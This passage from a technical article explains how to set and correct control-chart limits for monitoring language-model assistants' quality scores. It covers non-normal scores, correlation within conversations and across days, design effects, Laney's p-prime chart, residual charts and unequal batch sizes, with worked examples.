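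3. Repeat this 100,000 times.
4. On each chart, set the limits so that 0.135% of the simulated values fall below the lower one and 0.135% above the upper one.

For the coding assistant, the mean chart's limits would move from 0.840 and 0.960 to about 0.829 and 0.950. The false alarm rate returns to 0.27%, but the chart becomes slower to detect a decline. If the average shortfall rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the chance of an alarm per batch is 23% instead of 35%. The chart also becomes much quicker to detect an improvement. If the average shortfall halves to 0.05, the chance is 54% instead of 16%.

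Adjusting the limits delays detection much more when batches are small. For exponential data in batches of six, Schoonhoven and Does had to move the limit on the long-tailed side from 3.1 to 4.5 standard errors. This increased the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation in that direction from about 4.5 batches to 55. A team watching for declines seems to have little reason to accept that delay to avoid a false alarm rate of 1.3%.

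Corrected limits are needed more on the dispersion chart, because without them the coding assistant's chart would raise a false alarm about once every 11 days. However, the correction raises the upper limit from about 0.14 to about 0.21, which makes the chart less sensitive to real faults. If a fault lowers a tenth of replies by 0.50, the ordinary chart signals on about 80% of days, while the corrected chart signals on only about 25%.

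A p-chart of very low scores works better for this kind of fault. When nothing is wrong, 1.8% of the coding assistant's replies score below 0.60. An alarm set at four or more such replies in a batch of 25 goes off falsely about once in 960 batches and catches the fault on a third of days. An alarm set at three or more goes off falsely about once in 96 batches and catches it on 57% of days. The team has to choose the cut-off before it sees a fault, and the chart won't detect changes in spread among good replies. But it keeps most of the dispersion chart's usefulness, and its false alarm rate is easy to calculate. The same approach works for five-point ratings, with ones and twos counted as failures.

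Wheeler's warning about extreme values still applies to percentile limits. Even with 750 scores, the upper limit for s depends heavily on the few worst replies in the baseline, and one bad day left in by mistake could raise it a good deal. Wheeler accepts that exact limits might work as well as three-sigma limits for a predictable process with hundreds or thousands of values and no unusual ones, though he considers both conditions rare. Someone monitoring a language model can easily collect thousands of scores, but it is harder to be sure that none of them came from an undetected fault.

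### Distribution-free charts and transformations

Distribution-free charts do not assume a particular distribution, because they discard the sizes of the scores. A typical design ranks each new batch against the baseline scores and signals if the new ranks are too low or too high on average. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the false alarm rate does not depend on their distribution. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest such methods for the baseline stage, when a team cannot yet assume a particular distribution.

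A chart of average ranks detects a drop almost as well as a mean chart when every score falls by the same amount. For the coding assistant with normally distributed scores (mean 0.85, standard deviation 0.10, batches of 25), a drop of 0.05 in every score moves the average rank by 2.4 standard errors and the ordinary average by 2.5. But if a tenth of the scores fall by 0.50, the average rank moves only 0.9 standard errors, because a disastrous reply counts no more than any other at the bottom of the ranking. The rank chart would then signal on about 2% of days, compared with 37% for the mean chart. With the five-point ratings described earlier, two replies get the same rating about 43% of the time, so a rank method designed for continuous scores needs adjusting for ties.

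Transforming the scores changes their scale but keeps information about their size. The logarithms of lognormal lengths are exactly normal, so all the usual constants apply to them. SAS lists a simple transformation, such as the logarithm, as one option for charts of individual measurements, and notes that many authors find charts of batch averages work well without one.

Wheeler and his critics largely agree about nonlinear transformations. Wheeler (2010), in *Are You Sure We Don't Need Normally Distributed Data?*, argues that they distort the data and hide signals. Zwetsloot and colleagues would use them sparingly if at all, and only after establishing that the process is stable. They cite Khakifirooz, Tercero-Gómez and Woodall, who showed that transforming the data early can mask informative outliers, and Santiago and Smith, who found that a widely recommended power transformation of exponential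 data made decreases in the mean exceptionally hard to detect. When scores are near a ceiling, a decrease in their average shortfall from it is an improvement, so a team that applied this transformation to the shortfalls would struggle to tell whether a new version of its assistant was better.

Taking logarithms of reply lengths can hide an extreme reply. Suppose the median reply is 200 words, the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one reply in a batch of 25 gets stuck in a loop and runs to 2,000 words. The batch's standard deviation in words roughly triples, far exceeding its upper limit. On the log scale, the batch average moves by less than one standard error and s rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, still below its upper limit of 0.71, so neither chart would normally signal.

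Logarithms are still a sensible choice for lengths, because a dispersion chart of raw word counts would give a false alarm on roughly one day in ten. But the team should add a separate alarm for any single reply above a fixed length. With these figures, only about one reply in 36,000 would exceed a limit of 1,500 words by chance. No transformation can make pass-or-fail scores close to normal, because they take only two values on any scale.

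## Scores that are not independent

Dependence between scores mainly makes the x-bar chart less reliable, whereas non-normality mainly affects the s chart. Larger batches can make the effect of dependence much worse.

Dependence can occur within a batch or between consecutive batches. Suppose the customer-service assistant looks up answers in a help centre, and on Tuesday somebody publishes a page with the wrong refund policy. Every reply that uses the page scores badly, so Tuesday's scores resemble one another more than they resemble Monday's. If the page stays up for a week, each day's average also resembles the previous day's, whereas if an editor corrects it overnight, Wednesday's average is unrelated to Tuesday's. Correcting for correlation within batches may do nothing about correlation between them, so a team has to check for both.

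### Sources of dependence in language model traffic

Conversations are the most obvious source of dependence between scores, because a model reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one. A misunderstanding in the first turn can therefore lower the score of every later turn. Scores are also dependent when one customer sends ten of the day's 25 requests, or when the system retrieves the same document for many people. Xie suggests using the whole interaction, including its retrieved documents, tool results and user feedback, as the unit of analysis instead of a single prompt and response.

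Other influences last longer than a batch. Questions about a new product may continue for weeks, and weekend customers may ask different things from weekday customers. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* explains that factories began to notice correlation between successive measurements when automation let them measure more often. A team that switches from daily to hourly batches may notice it for the same reason. If the correlation between successive hourly averages is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each additional hour, the correlation between averages 24 hours apart is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08.

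### Correlation inside a batch

The simplest model gives every batch its own level. Each score is then

score = μ + b + e

where b is the batch's departure from the long-run mean μ, shared by all its scores, and e is different for each score. If the total variance is σ², let b have variance ρσ² and e have variance (1 − ρ)σ². Two scores from the same batch share b and nothing else, so the correlation between them is ρ.

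Averaging n scores reduces the variance of the e part by a factor of n but leaves b untouched:

Var(mean) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Meanwhile the standard deviation within the batch cannot detect b at all, because subtracting the batch's own mean removes it. The average of s² is therefore not σ² but

E[s²] = σ²(1 − ρ)

Both effects make the mean chart's limits too narrow. The team puts them at three times s/√n, but in true standard errors their distance from the centre is only

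3 × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For the customer-service assistant, with σ = 10 and batches of 25, a ρ of 0.05 reduces the usual s to about 9.75 and the limits to ±5.85. The true standard error of the batch mean rises from 2 to 2.97, so the limits are less than two true standard errors from the centre. The chart gives a false alarm about every 21 days instead of once a year.

The table gives the mean chart's false alarm rate for normal scores and a long baseline.

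| Batch size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 12% | 41% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 22% | 57% | 79% |

Larger batches make the problem worse because the limits narrow while the level still varies just as much from batch to batch. With 500 ratings a day, the assistant's limits would be ±1.3, but the daily level alone has a standard deviation of 2.2. The chart would measure each day's level accurately and raise alarms because the level differs from day to day. Those differences may be real, but they are common-cause variation if nobody can find or remove their causes.

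Singh and Dar (2017), in *Control Charts for Mean for Non-Normally Correlated Data*, calculated false alarm rates assuming the engineers know σ. With batches of five and a ρ of 0.2, they found a rate of 2.5%. The table's 5% is higher because a real team estimates σ from the spread within batches, which correlation reduces. In the same paper, an excess kurtosis of 2 in independent scores raises the rate from 0.27% to only 0.54%, so for the mean chart it makes sense to check independence before normality.

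A negative ρ has the opposite effect, and reused prompts make the limits too wide for the same reason.

### Several conversations in one batch

Often only some of the scores in a batch are correlated. The formulas still hold if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of scores. Suppose the 25 ratings come from five conversations with five replies each, and two replies from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.4. Each reply shares a conversation with four of the other 24, so the average correlation is 4 × 0.4/24, or 0.067, and the false alarm rate is about 7%.

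Here a larger batch does not raise the false alarm rate, as long as the extra replies come from new conversations. With 100 conversations of five replies, the average correlation drops to 0.003 and the false alarm rate is still about 6%. Trying two batch sizes can therefore help a team identify the cause. A false alarm rate that climbs steeply with n suggests an influence shared by the whole batch, such as a server or the judge.

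Neighbouring turns may also be more strongly correlated than distant ones. Minitab simulated batches of five consecutive measurements from a process of this kind. The mean chart's false alarm rate was 1.5% when the correlation between neighbours was 0.2, 5.5% when it was 0.4, and 36% when it was 0.8. Minitab considers the chart almost meaningless at correlations of 0.4 or above. The formula above gives the same rates if it uses the average correlation over all ten pairs in a batch, which is 0.22 when the correlation between neighbours is 0.4.

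Dependence affects the s chart less than the x-bar chart. A level shared by the whole batch does not change s, either in the baseline or later. But when a batch contains five conversations of five replies each, s varies about 28% more than the limits allow for, which raises the false alarm rate from about 0.3% to 2%.

Correlation can make the two charts, used together, unreliable for identifying what changed. In *On the Impact of Falsely Assuming I.I.D. Output*, Morais, Ramos and colleagues (2014) simulated paired charts with batches of five in which only the spread had changed. When the standard deviation rose by 20% and the scores were independent, the mean chart signalled first 33% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring scores, it signalled first 83% of the time. Much of that increase must come from ordinary false alarms, because correlation of this strength makes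 their mean chart give false alarms about ten times as often. A team would still look for a shift in quality that had not happened.

### Correlation from one batch to the next

The standard model of dependence over time is first-order autocorrelation, in which each batch average keeps a fixed fraction φ of the previous one's departure from the mean:

averageₜ − μ = φ(averageₜ₋₁ − μ) + new variation

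With φ = 0.5, if one day's score is four points below the mean, then on average the next day's score is two points below and the following day's is one point below.

If the limits are exactly three true standard deviations of the batch averages from the centre, autocorrelation leaves the overall share of false alarms at 0.27%, but the alarms cluster. After a false alarm, the chance that the next batch also falls outside the limits is about 6% when φ is 0.5 and 28% when φ is 0.8. Because the same number of alarms comes in fewer groups, the average wait for the first one is somewhat longer than 370 batches.

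A run of false alarms is easy to mistake for a lasting decline. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* gives the chance of two false alarms in a row as about seven in a million, which holds for independent batches. When φ is 0.8, the chance is more than 700 in a million, so a team that waits for a second alarm before waking an engineer gets much less protection against false alarms than it expects.

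The limits are usually also wrong, because teams estimate the spread from scores collected close together. Maragah and Woodall (1992), in *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*, studied the chart for individual measurements, which sets its limits from moving ranges, the absolute differences between successive points. They simulated small samples and found that positive autocorrelation increased the number of false alarms. Negative autocorrelation could make the limits so wide that the chart missed significant shifts.

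Positively correlated successive points lie closer together than uncorrelated ones, so moving ranges estimate σ√(1 − φ) instead of σ. For a long series with φ = 0.4, the limits are 2.32 true standard deviations from the centre and 2% of points fall outside, which matches Minitab's simulation. With φ = −0.4, the limits are 3.55 true standard deviations away, and a false alarm occurs only about once in 2,600 points. Negative autocorrelation is less common, but it could arise if a team adjusted the assistant's instructions after every bad day and overcorrected.

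These problems are common in other fields. Most of the 235 data sets in *The Problem of Misplaced Control Limits* (Alwan and Roberts, 1995) violated the usual assumptions. Two of the 235 came from leading statisticians, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. Medical laboratories have these problems too. Winkel and Zhang report in *Serial Correlation of QC Data on the Use of Proper Control Charts* that autocorrelation in biochemical data may both increase false alarms and reduce true ones.

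### Clustering in language model evaluations

Researchers who test language models have met the same problem when calculating error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the usual starting point. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and Anthropic lists DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD as examples. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong together. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes as

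clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (xᵢ − mean)(xⱼ − mean))

The sum covers every pair of different questions about the same passage, in both orders. If scores for one passage tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the corrected standard error could be more than three times the uncorrected one. In that case, a mean chart based on the uncorrected standard error would have limits within one true standard error of the centre, and about a third of batches would signal even if the model had not changed.

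Later papers usually express the effect as a variance ratio called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scores in each cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this ratio to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the number of independent scores that would be equally informative.

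The reported values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) used 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, to study when language models using retrieved sources name individual people. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

Even weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. Treating subjects as clusters gave a median design effect of 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.001. For two of the nine pairs of models, the design effects were 6.7 and 31.5 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap between the models. These figures describe differences between models rather than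 the scores of a single model, and they all come from test sets, so a team needs to measure the correlation in its own traffic.

### Estimating the correlation from the baseline

The simplest way to check for dependence is to compare the standard deviation of the baseline's batch averages with the average s divided by √n. The team already has both numbers, and they should be close if scores are independent. With 30 batches of 25 independent scores, the standard deviation of the batch averages is more than 22% higher only about one time in 20.

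To estimate ρ itself:

1. Calculate the variance of the batch averages and multiply it by n. Call the result B.
2. Average the values of s² from all the batches. Call the result W.
3. Calculate ρ = (B − W)/(B + (n − 1)W).

Suppose the customer-service assistant's 30 daily averages have a standard deviation of 2.97, while the average s² is 95. The usual formula predicts a standard deviation of about 1.95, so the observed figure is 52% too large. B is 25 × 2.97², or about 220, and

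ρ = (220 − 95)/(220 + 24 × 95) = 0.05

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* uses the same kind of estimator and replaces negative values with zero. For a control chart, a clearly negative value is worth keeping because it may indicate a reused prompt set or a fixed mix of tasks.

Thirty batches give only a rough estimate of ρ. In this example the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.11, which corresponds to false alarm rates from 1.5% to 14%. According to *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, the standard minimum for estimating clustered error is about 50 clusters. With fewer, the estimates tend to be too low. Each batch is a cluster here, so a team should collect at least 50 batches if it can, because scoring more replies per day does not add clusters.

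The estimate also assumes that the assistant's quality stayed the same throughout the baseline. If the assistant got worse halfway through, the difference between the two halves inflates B and looks like correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids a similar mistake with repeated pass-or-fail judgments by calculating the design effect separately for correct and incorrect responses. Otherwise, a judge that reliably told them apart would seem to have highly correlated errors. In *Who Gets Named*, combining the two groups in one comparison raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35. A team that knows of an update during its baseline should estimate ρ separately before and after the update.

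If scores are correlated within conversations, the team needs to record which conversation each reply belongs to. It can then apply Miller's formula or fit a statistical model that gives each conversation its own level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that the two approaches agree when all pairs within a cluster are equally correlated. If they disagree, that suggests a more complicated pattern, such as neighbouring turns being more alike than distant ones.

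The natural way to check for dependence between batches is to correlate each batch average with the one before. But with 30 averages, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.18, so the check would miss an autocorrelation of 0.3 more often than not. The Ljung-Box test, which the factory study applied to its batch averages, combines the correlations at several time gaps. If the gaps include seven days, the test can detect a weekly cycle that comparing successive days would miss.

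### One score per conversation

If scores from the same conversation are correlated, the best fix is to choose 25 conversations at random and score one reply from each. The ordinary formulas then apply. For the assistant, the true standard error falls from 3.2, with five replies from each of five conversations, to 2.0 with the same number of ratings. The same approach works when scores are correlated within users or documents.

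If conversations are scarce, the team can score every reply and average within each conversation first. *GYROval* quotes a similar recommendation from Miller for repeated answers to one question. The mean of five such averages has a standard error of 3.2, compared with 4.5 for the mean of one randomly chosen reply from each of five conversations. But averaging hides isolated failures. A single reply that scores 50 points too low reduces the average of a five-turn conversation by only 10 points. A team worried about such failures could also chart each conversation's lowest score.

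Neither version helps if everything scored on the same day shares an influence. For example, a faulty server or a changed help page can affect 25 separate conversations at once.

### Limits from the spread of the batch averages

When whole days differ for reasons the team cannot remove, it can treat each batch average as a single measurement. The limits then come from the moving ranges of the averages:

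centre line ± 2.66 × average moving range

The constant 2.66 is 3/1.128, because the average moving range of independent normal values is 1.128 standard deviations. For the assistant with a ρ of 0.05, the average moving range is about 3.35 and the limits are ±8.9. If the daily levels are independent of one another, the false alarm rate returns to 0.27%. The dispersion chart can stay as it is. Quality engineers call these two charts, together with a chart of the moving ranges, a three-way chart.

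Detection is slower with the wider limits. A six-point fall would trigger an alarm on about half of days with the narrow limits, but on only 16% with the wider ones. Scoring more replies helps much less than it would if the scores were independent. Going from 25 to 100 replies a day narrows the limits from ±8.9 to ±7.3, and variation in the daily level keeps them from falling below ±6.7 however many replies are scored. Finding out why days differ could narrow them much further.

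The wider limits also need a longer baseline. An estimate of spread from the moving ranges of 30 batch averages is typically off by about 17%, compared with less than 3% for an estimate from the 750 individual scores.

### Laney's chart for pass rates

Pass rates have the same problem, and it is easier to see in large batches. Suppose a team checks 500 replies a day and 95% pass. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points, so an ordinary p-chart has limits of about 92.1% and 97.9%. If the underlying pass rate also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true standard deviation of the daily results is 1.8 points. About 10% of days then give a false alarm, even though ρ is only 0.005.

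In 2002 the statistician David Laney proposed the p-prime chart, which adjusts the limits in three steps:

1. Convert each day's pass rate to a z-score by subtracting the overall pass rate and dividing by that day's binomial standard error.
2. Average the moving ranges of the z-scores and divide by 1.128 to get σz.
3. Put the limits at the overall pass rate ± 3 × σz × the binomial standard error.

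If the results vary only as much as the binomial formula predicts, σz is close to 1 and the chart is an ordinary p-chart. In the example σz is about 1.8, so the lower limit moves to 89.6% and the upper limit rises above 100%, where it has no effect. The square of σz is another estimate of the design effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* calculates a similar ratio of observed to binomial variance, but sets a minimum of 1. Laney's σz can fall below 1, which makes the limits narrower than those of the p-chart.

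Like the wider mean chart, Laney's p-prime chart gives fewer false alarms but is also less likely to detect a real drop. If the pass rate drops to 91%, the ordinary chart signals on about 71% of days and the p-prime chart on 24%.

Wheeler has recommended the even simpler method of plotting the pass rates on a chart for individual measurements. Zwetsloot and colleagues accept this if the variation between batches consists only of common causes and sampling error. The same condition applies to Laney's chart, because any other variation in the baseline also increases σz.

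### Charts of residuals

A residual chart uses a model to predict each batch average from earlier ones and plots the prediction errors, or residuals. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and ordinary limits apply to them.

A very simple model can account for a regular cycle. Suppose the assistant's weekend replies normally average four points less than its weekday ones, and scores are otherwise independent. On a mean chart centred at 72, about 6% of weekend days would give a false alarm. Subtracting the weekday mean from weekday scores and the weekend mean from weekend scores removes the problem. A separate mean for each day of the week would be less reliable, because a 30-day baseline has only four or five of each day.

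For first-order autocorrelation the residual is

residual = (today's average − μ) − φ(yesterday's average − μ)

Charting residuals makes a lasting fall in quality harder to detect after the first day. The first residual after the fall includes all of it, but each later residual is calculated from two low days and includes only a fraction 1 − φ. Suppose the assistant's daily averages have a standard deviation of 2.97 and a φ of 0.5, and the true mean drops by six points. The residual chart has a 25% chance of an alarm on the first day and about 3% on each later day, so it takes 23 days on average to signal. A chart of the averages themselves, with limits at three times their true standard deviation, has only a 16% chance on the first day but takes fewer than ten days on average.

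Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015) cite earlier work by Zhang that reached the same conclusion, that residual charts have a better chance of catching a shift at the first point but may take a long time to signal if they miss it there. Morais and colleagues show that when paired charts use residuals and only the spread changes, the mean chart is no more likely to signal first than with independent scores. But when the mean shifted by half a standard deviation, the chance that the variance chart would signal first rose from 6% with independent scores to 17% with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores.

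Residual charts also need plenty of data. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend splitting the baseline in two, fitting the model to the first part and calculating the limits from its prediction errors in the second. A 30-day baseline would leave 15 days for each, which is too little to estimate φ well. The factory study considered modelling its autocorrelated temperatures but did not, because the factory wanted to keep simple rules for stopping the line. Most teams monitoring a language model would probably do well to make the same choice, apart from removing an obvious weekly cycle, because daily averages on the original scale are easier to explain to the person who has to investigate an alarm.

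### How wider limits can absorb drift

Every method that widens the limits to cover day-to-day variation assumes that this variation is harmless. If the baseline already contains drift, the method treats the drift as normal.

Limits based on the spread of the daily averages can hide a gradual fall during the baseline, as well as a sudden one like the summariser's. Suppose the assistant's scores are independent within each day, but its true average falls steadily by nine points over a 30-day baseline. At the level reached on the last day, limits of ±6, based on the spread within batches, have a 23% chance of raising an alarm. Limits at three times the standard deviation of the daily averages are about ±10 and have only a 0.3% chance.

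Moving ranges offer some protection against drift widening the limits, because drift adds only about 0.3 points between successive days. In this example they would keep the limits near ±6. *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts* (1994) recommends short-term estimates of this kind over the standard deviation of the whole series. But moving ranges reflect only day-to-day changes, so they are unsuitable for averages that wander naturally. With a φ of 0.5, they would give a false alarm rate of 3.4%.

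A slow decline and natural wandering can look the same over 30 days, so no formula can distinguish them. A longer baseline helps, since averages that wander around a stable mean eventually return to it. Scoring a fixed prompt set also helps, because changes in customers' questions cannot affect those scores.

Limits that move with the data carry a greater risk. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* (1995) describes a chart whose centre line follows a weighted average of recent measurements. This chart suits a process that wanders harmlessly, but if a model got slightly worse every week, the centre line would fall too. The paper adds tracking signal tests to improve detection. A simpler safeguard is to write down the largest lasting fall in quality the company would accept before calculating any limits. If that is five points and the corrected limits are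 ±8.9, wider limits have not solved the problem, and the team should look for the causes of the day-to-day variation.

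## Batches of unequal size and charts read too early

The control limits depend on the batch size n, which changes with traffic when a batch is everything that arrived in an hour or a day. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform hosting thousands of models and found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lowest overnight and at weekends. Overall traffic peaked around late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined into early 2026, so a typical batch size can go out of date. A single model may not have a regular daily pattern. *Prism* (2025) compared each model's request rates on consecutive days in four sets of traffic records and found correlations near zero.

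Suppose the document summariser's team switches to hourly batches and has the judge rate every summary. The ratings have a true mean of 0.82 and a true standard deviation of 0.12. The summariser produces 25 summaries an hour for eight hours overnight, 100 an hour for another eight, and 400 an hour for the busiest eight.

### One set of limits for a typical size

The team could calculate limits for a batch of 100, which would be 0.82 ± 0.036 on the mean chart, and use them all day. For a batch of n scores, those limits are 3√(n/100) true standard errors from the centre, which is 1.5 for a batch of 25 and 6 for a batch of 400.

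| Batch size | Correct mean limits | Correct dispersion limits | Mean chart false alarms with limits for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 0.072 | 0.067 to 0.170 | 13% |
| 50 | ± 0.051 | 0.083 to 0.156 | 3.4% |
| 100 | ± 0.036 | 0.094 to 0.145 | 0.27% |
| 200 | ± 0.025 | 0.102 to 0.138 | 0.002% |
| 400 | ± 0.018 | 0.107 to 0.133 | practically none |

The dispersion chart has the same problem. With limits for 100 scores, it gives a false alarm on about 14% of batches of 25, so about two hours each night would have a false alarm on at least one of the two charts. During the day, the x-bar chart is too insensitive. If the true mean falls by 0.03, a batch of 400 has only a 16% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 98% if the limits were calculated for 400 scores.

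TIBCO's *Quality Control Introductory Overview* suggests using the average batch size, which it considers adequate if sizes are reasonably similar. Minitab's *Specify parameters for control limits and center lines* also warns about large differences. The summariser's average is 175 because the busy hours raise it, and limits for that size would increase the overnight false alarm rate on the mean chart to 26%. If sizes stay within 10% of the assumed size, the rate stays between about 0.17% and 0.44%, which most teams could accept.

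### Limits for each batch

The exact solution is to calculate limits from each batch's own n:

mean chart: 0.82 ± 3 × 0.12/√n

dispersion chart: 0.12 × (c4 ± 3√(1 − c4²)), with c4 calculated for that n

The limits then change in steps, widening at night and narrowing during the day. The dispersion chart's centre line also moves, but only from 0.1188 at n = 25 to 0.1199 at n = 400. A team that uses percentile limits has to simulate them separately for each batch size.

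Stepped limits are harder to read, and JMP disables its supplementary tests for patterns of points when batch sizes differ. TIBCO's alternative is to plot each batch's distance from the centre in standard errors, which makes the limits straight lines at ±3. This hides the average score, so it helps to print that score beside any alarm.

Unequal sizes also affect the baseline calculations. For the centre line, *Setting up a Control Chart Using Subgroups of Varying Sizes* (1990) weights each batch mean by its size, which is the same as averaging all the scores. The spread is less straightforward. By default, SAS's *XSCHART Statement* divides each batch's s by its own c4 and takes an unweighted average. It also offers a weighted average, in which each batch has the weight

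c4²/(1 − c4²)

Each batch's estimate of σ, s/c4, is weighted by σ² divided by the estimate's variance, so more precise estimates count for more. The weight is about 48 for a batch of 25 and 798 for a batch of 400, nearly proportional to n − 1. If half the baseline batches have 25 scores and half have 400, an unweighted average needs nearly five times as many batches to be as precise as the weighted one. The pooled standard deviation also works once the baseline is clean.

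Both weighted methods assume that large and small batches have the same true spread. If overnight summaries had a standard deviation of 0.15, the weighted average from this baseline would be about 0.122, because the large daytime batches get most of the weight, and the overnight false alarm rate would be 1.5%. The average s/c4 values for quiet and busy hours are worth comparing before combining them.

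### A random sample of fixed size

*Setting up a Control Chart Using Subgroups of Varying Sizes* also considers discarding scores at random until every batch is the size of the smallest, but advises against it if that would remove more than about 10% of the data. Here it would remove 86% of the ratings. The team can avoid collecting those extra ratings by choosing 25 summaries at random from each hour and sending only those to the judge. This takes 600 ratings a day instead of 4,200 and makes one set of limits correct for every batch.

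The sample has to cover the whole hour, because the first 25 requests might all come from one customer's automated job. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 of the 2,412 clients using one of Alibaba's models sent 90% of its requests, and it traces most bursts to a few large clients. A program can give every output the same chance of selection without knowing the hour's total in advance. It stores the first 25 outputs, then keeps each later output, the kth, with probability 25/k, replacing one of the stored 25 at random.

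A fixed sample makes detection slower at busy times. A fall of 0.03 has a 4% chance of triggering an alarm in each batch of 25, whatever the hour. A fixed sample is still the best default for judge ratings, and the team can enlarge it to detect smaller changes. For scores that take almost no compute, such as lengths or automatic format checks, it makes more sense to keep all the data and recalculate the limits.

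### When batches are so large that everything signals

With 10,000 scores per batch, the mean chart's limits are only ±0.0036. If the judge becomes slightly stricter and every score falls by 0.005, each batch has an 88% chance of triggering an alarm, although no customer would notice the difference. Any influence shared by a whole batch adds more alarms.

In 2019 Woodall and Faltin argued that control charts should ignore changes too small to matter in practice. Zwetsloot and colleagues, who include Woodall, likewise argue that engineers in a growing number of applications don't want to detect every change as quickly as possible, however small, though nearly all research on live monitoring assumes they do. Acting on statistical significance alone wastes time and money. The idea of widening the control limits for this reason goes back to the 1950s.

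Kuiper and Goedhart (2024), in *Optimized control charts using indifference regions*, show how to calculate such limits. The team first chooses the largest change it can accept and the smallest change it wants to detect quickly. Between the two is an indifference region, where it doesn't much matter whether the chart signals. If the largest acceptable change is δ₀ standard errors, the limits go L standard errors from the centre, where L solves

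1/370 = 1 − Φ(L − δ₀) + Φ(−L − δ₀)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 370 is the desired average run length when the mean has moved by exactly δ₀. Unless δ₀ is very small, the last term is negligible and L is about δ₀ + 2.78. In units of the score, each limit is therefore

largest acceptable change + 2.78 × σ/√n

from the centre. Suppose the summariser's owners can accept a change of 0.01 but want to know about a change of 0.02. With 10,000 scores the limits are ±0.0133. A change of 0.005 then almost never triggers an alarm, and a change of 0.02 almost always does. About 2,400 scores would be enough to detect the larger change in 90% of batches, so the team could also score less.

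Raising the chart's confidence level is a weaker remedy. *Beyond the Statistics* (Schaeffers, 2026) describes a new car industry manual that lets companies choose this level instead of always using 99.73%. But the confidence level only sets how many standard errors the limits are from the centre line, so the limits still shrink as batches grow. At 99.99%, the limits for a batch of 10,000 scores would be ±0.0047, and the harmless fall of 0.005 would trigger an alarm 61% of the time. Wheeler, commenting on the article, compares the manual's approach to "trying to shave with an axe", though he agrees that the aim is to detect changes with economic consequences.

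One risk of limits based on practical importance is that a small change in the average can conceal a serious fault. A fall of 0.005 in the mean score might mean that every summary is very slightly worse, or that 1% of summaries score 0.50 lower. In the second case the standard deviation rises from 0.12 to 0.13, well above the upper dispersion limit of about 0.123 for normally distributed scores in a batch of this size. A team that widens the mean chart's limits should therefore keep a sensitive dispersion chart, with percentile limits if the scores aren't normally distributed, or a chart of very low scores.

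Schaeffers warns of the other risk, that limits recalculated from recent data will follow a slow decline. Ten monthly falls of 0.009 would each be acceptable, but together they would lower the average from 0.82 to 0.73. The acceptable change therefore has to be measured from a fixed baseline.

### When busy hours bring harder requests

Recalculating the limits for each n corrects the standard error, but the limits are still valid only if large and small batches have the same true mean. The means may differ if the people who use a system at busy times ask for different things. For one general-purpose model, Xiang and colleagues found that the average input was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while the average output was 18% shorter. They attribute such shifts mainly to large clients becoming more or less active, since each client's own requests changed little. Length is only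 a rough guide to difficulty, but a changing mix of clients could easily change the average score too.

Deadlines could have a similar effect. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a tutoring bot that received 19 requests on one of its busier days in early September 2024, 57 during a module on quantum mechanics and 92 on the day of an exam. Students may well ask harder questions before an exam, but request counts don't measure difficulty.

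Suppose the summariser has equal numbers of quiet and busy hours. Quiet hours bring 100 summaries averaging 0.84, and busy hours bring 400 averaging 0.815. Weighting by size gives a centre line of 0.82. Even with the correct limits for each n, the chart signals a false improvement in 9% of quiet hours. It is also slow to detect a decline in quiet hours. When n is 100, a fall of 0.036 from the centre line would trigger an alarm half the time, but the same fall from 0.84 triggers one only 5% of the time.

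Taking a fixed-size sample from each batch does not remove the difference in means between quiet and busy hours, and if the team stops recording how many requests arrived, it loses information that could help explain the difference. The team should store that number with every batch and plot batch averages against it during the baseline period. If the two are related, separate centre lines for quiet and busy hours may be enough. Where traffic is as irregular as in *Prism*, the centre line should depend on the number of requests instead of the time of day.

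Before making this correction, the team should find out why busy hours score lower. In JMP's *On 100 years of the Shewhart control chart*, Woodall and Annie Dudley say that if a factory's quality is consistently worse on Mondays, engineers should look for the reason. They accept modelling a cycle and charting the forecast errors when the cycle is unavoidable, as with contagious diseases. The team can't avoid harder requests, but it can prevent an overloaded document store from returning incomplete files, and adjusting the centre line would hide that fault. The team can tell the two explanations apart by running the fixed prompt set at both quiet and busy times.

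### Why a rolling average is not a Shewhart chart

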